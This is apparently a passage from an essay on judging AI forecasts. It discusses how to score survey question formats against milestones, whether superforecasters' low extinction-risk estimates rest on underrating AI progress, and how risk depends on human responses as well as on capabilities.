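One milestone is enough to change the winner. The test would be weak even if the ten milestones were unrelated, and it is weaker because a single advance in language models can bring about several of them at once.

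The researchers would also have to score milestones that haven't happened. By late 2026, scoring only those already reached would favor the form with earlier dates, because every milestone on the list would have come early. Scoring the mathematics question by itself has the same defect.

No published study seems to have made the comparison with ESPAI's milestones. AI Impacts could now do so for its first survey, because respondents estimated in 2016 how likely milestones were within ten years, and that period ended in 2026. Since many milestones are open to interpretation, it would need to judge each one without knowing which form of the question gave the earlier date.

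Even if one question form clearly produced more accurate forecasts, it might do so for the wrong reason. If researchers underestimate AI progress and the fixed-probabilities form leads them to give earlier dates, the two errors partly cancel, and the form scores well without recording their beliefs any more accurately. The same shift would make forecasts about carbon capture worse, because the XPT's participants were already too optimistic about it. A form that scored better on both kinds of technology would be much more trustworthy for questions about 2100.

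### From capabilities to danger

Critics can argue from this record that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk rest partly on a mistake. AI can't cause extinction unless it becomes very capable, and the superforecasters wrongly thought rapid improvement unlikely. By this argument, readers should put more trust in people who expected the progress.

The argument has some force, but in the survey that followed the XPT, superforecasters' median for extinction rose only to 1% even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, compared with the experts' 6%. Correcting a mistake about when AGI will arrive can't close the rest of the gap, unless AGI in 2030 would be much more dangerous than AGI in 2069.

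The main reply to the critics is that danger also depends on what people do. Suppose Petra sees a 20% chance of dangerously capable AI by 2050, and a 5% chance that people would then fail to prevent a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of the risk is 1%. After the events of 2026, she raises the first figure to 80%. If nothing else changes, her overall estimate rises to 4%. If the same events frighten governments into acting and the chance of failure falls to 2%, her estimate is 1.6%. If progress is too fast for governments to keep up and the chance of failure rises to 10%, her estimate is 8%. Her poor record on capabilities is a reason to revise the 20%, but it isn't evidence about whether the chance of failure is 2%, 5% or 10%.

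This reply also limits what the experts' results can show. The XPT's specialists gave AI a higher chance of success on four tests than superforecasters did, but none of those tests involved a government, a company's safety policy or an attempt to misuse a model. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, forecasters could have been roughly right about danger even if they were badly wrong about mathematics.

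Researchers can also check forecasts of human responses, such as LEAP's on whether governments will restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. One such question would prove little, for the same reason that one theorem does. A few dozen, covering safety testing, misuse and how quickly companies withdraw a faulty model, would test forecasters' judgement about how people respond to AI, which benchmark forecasts do not test.
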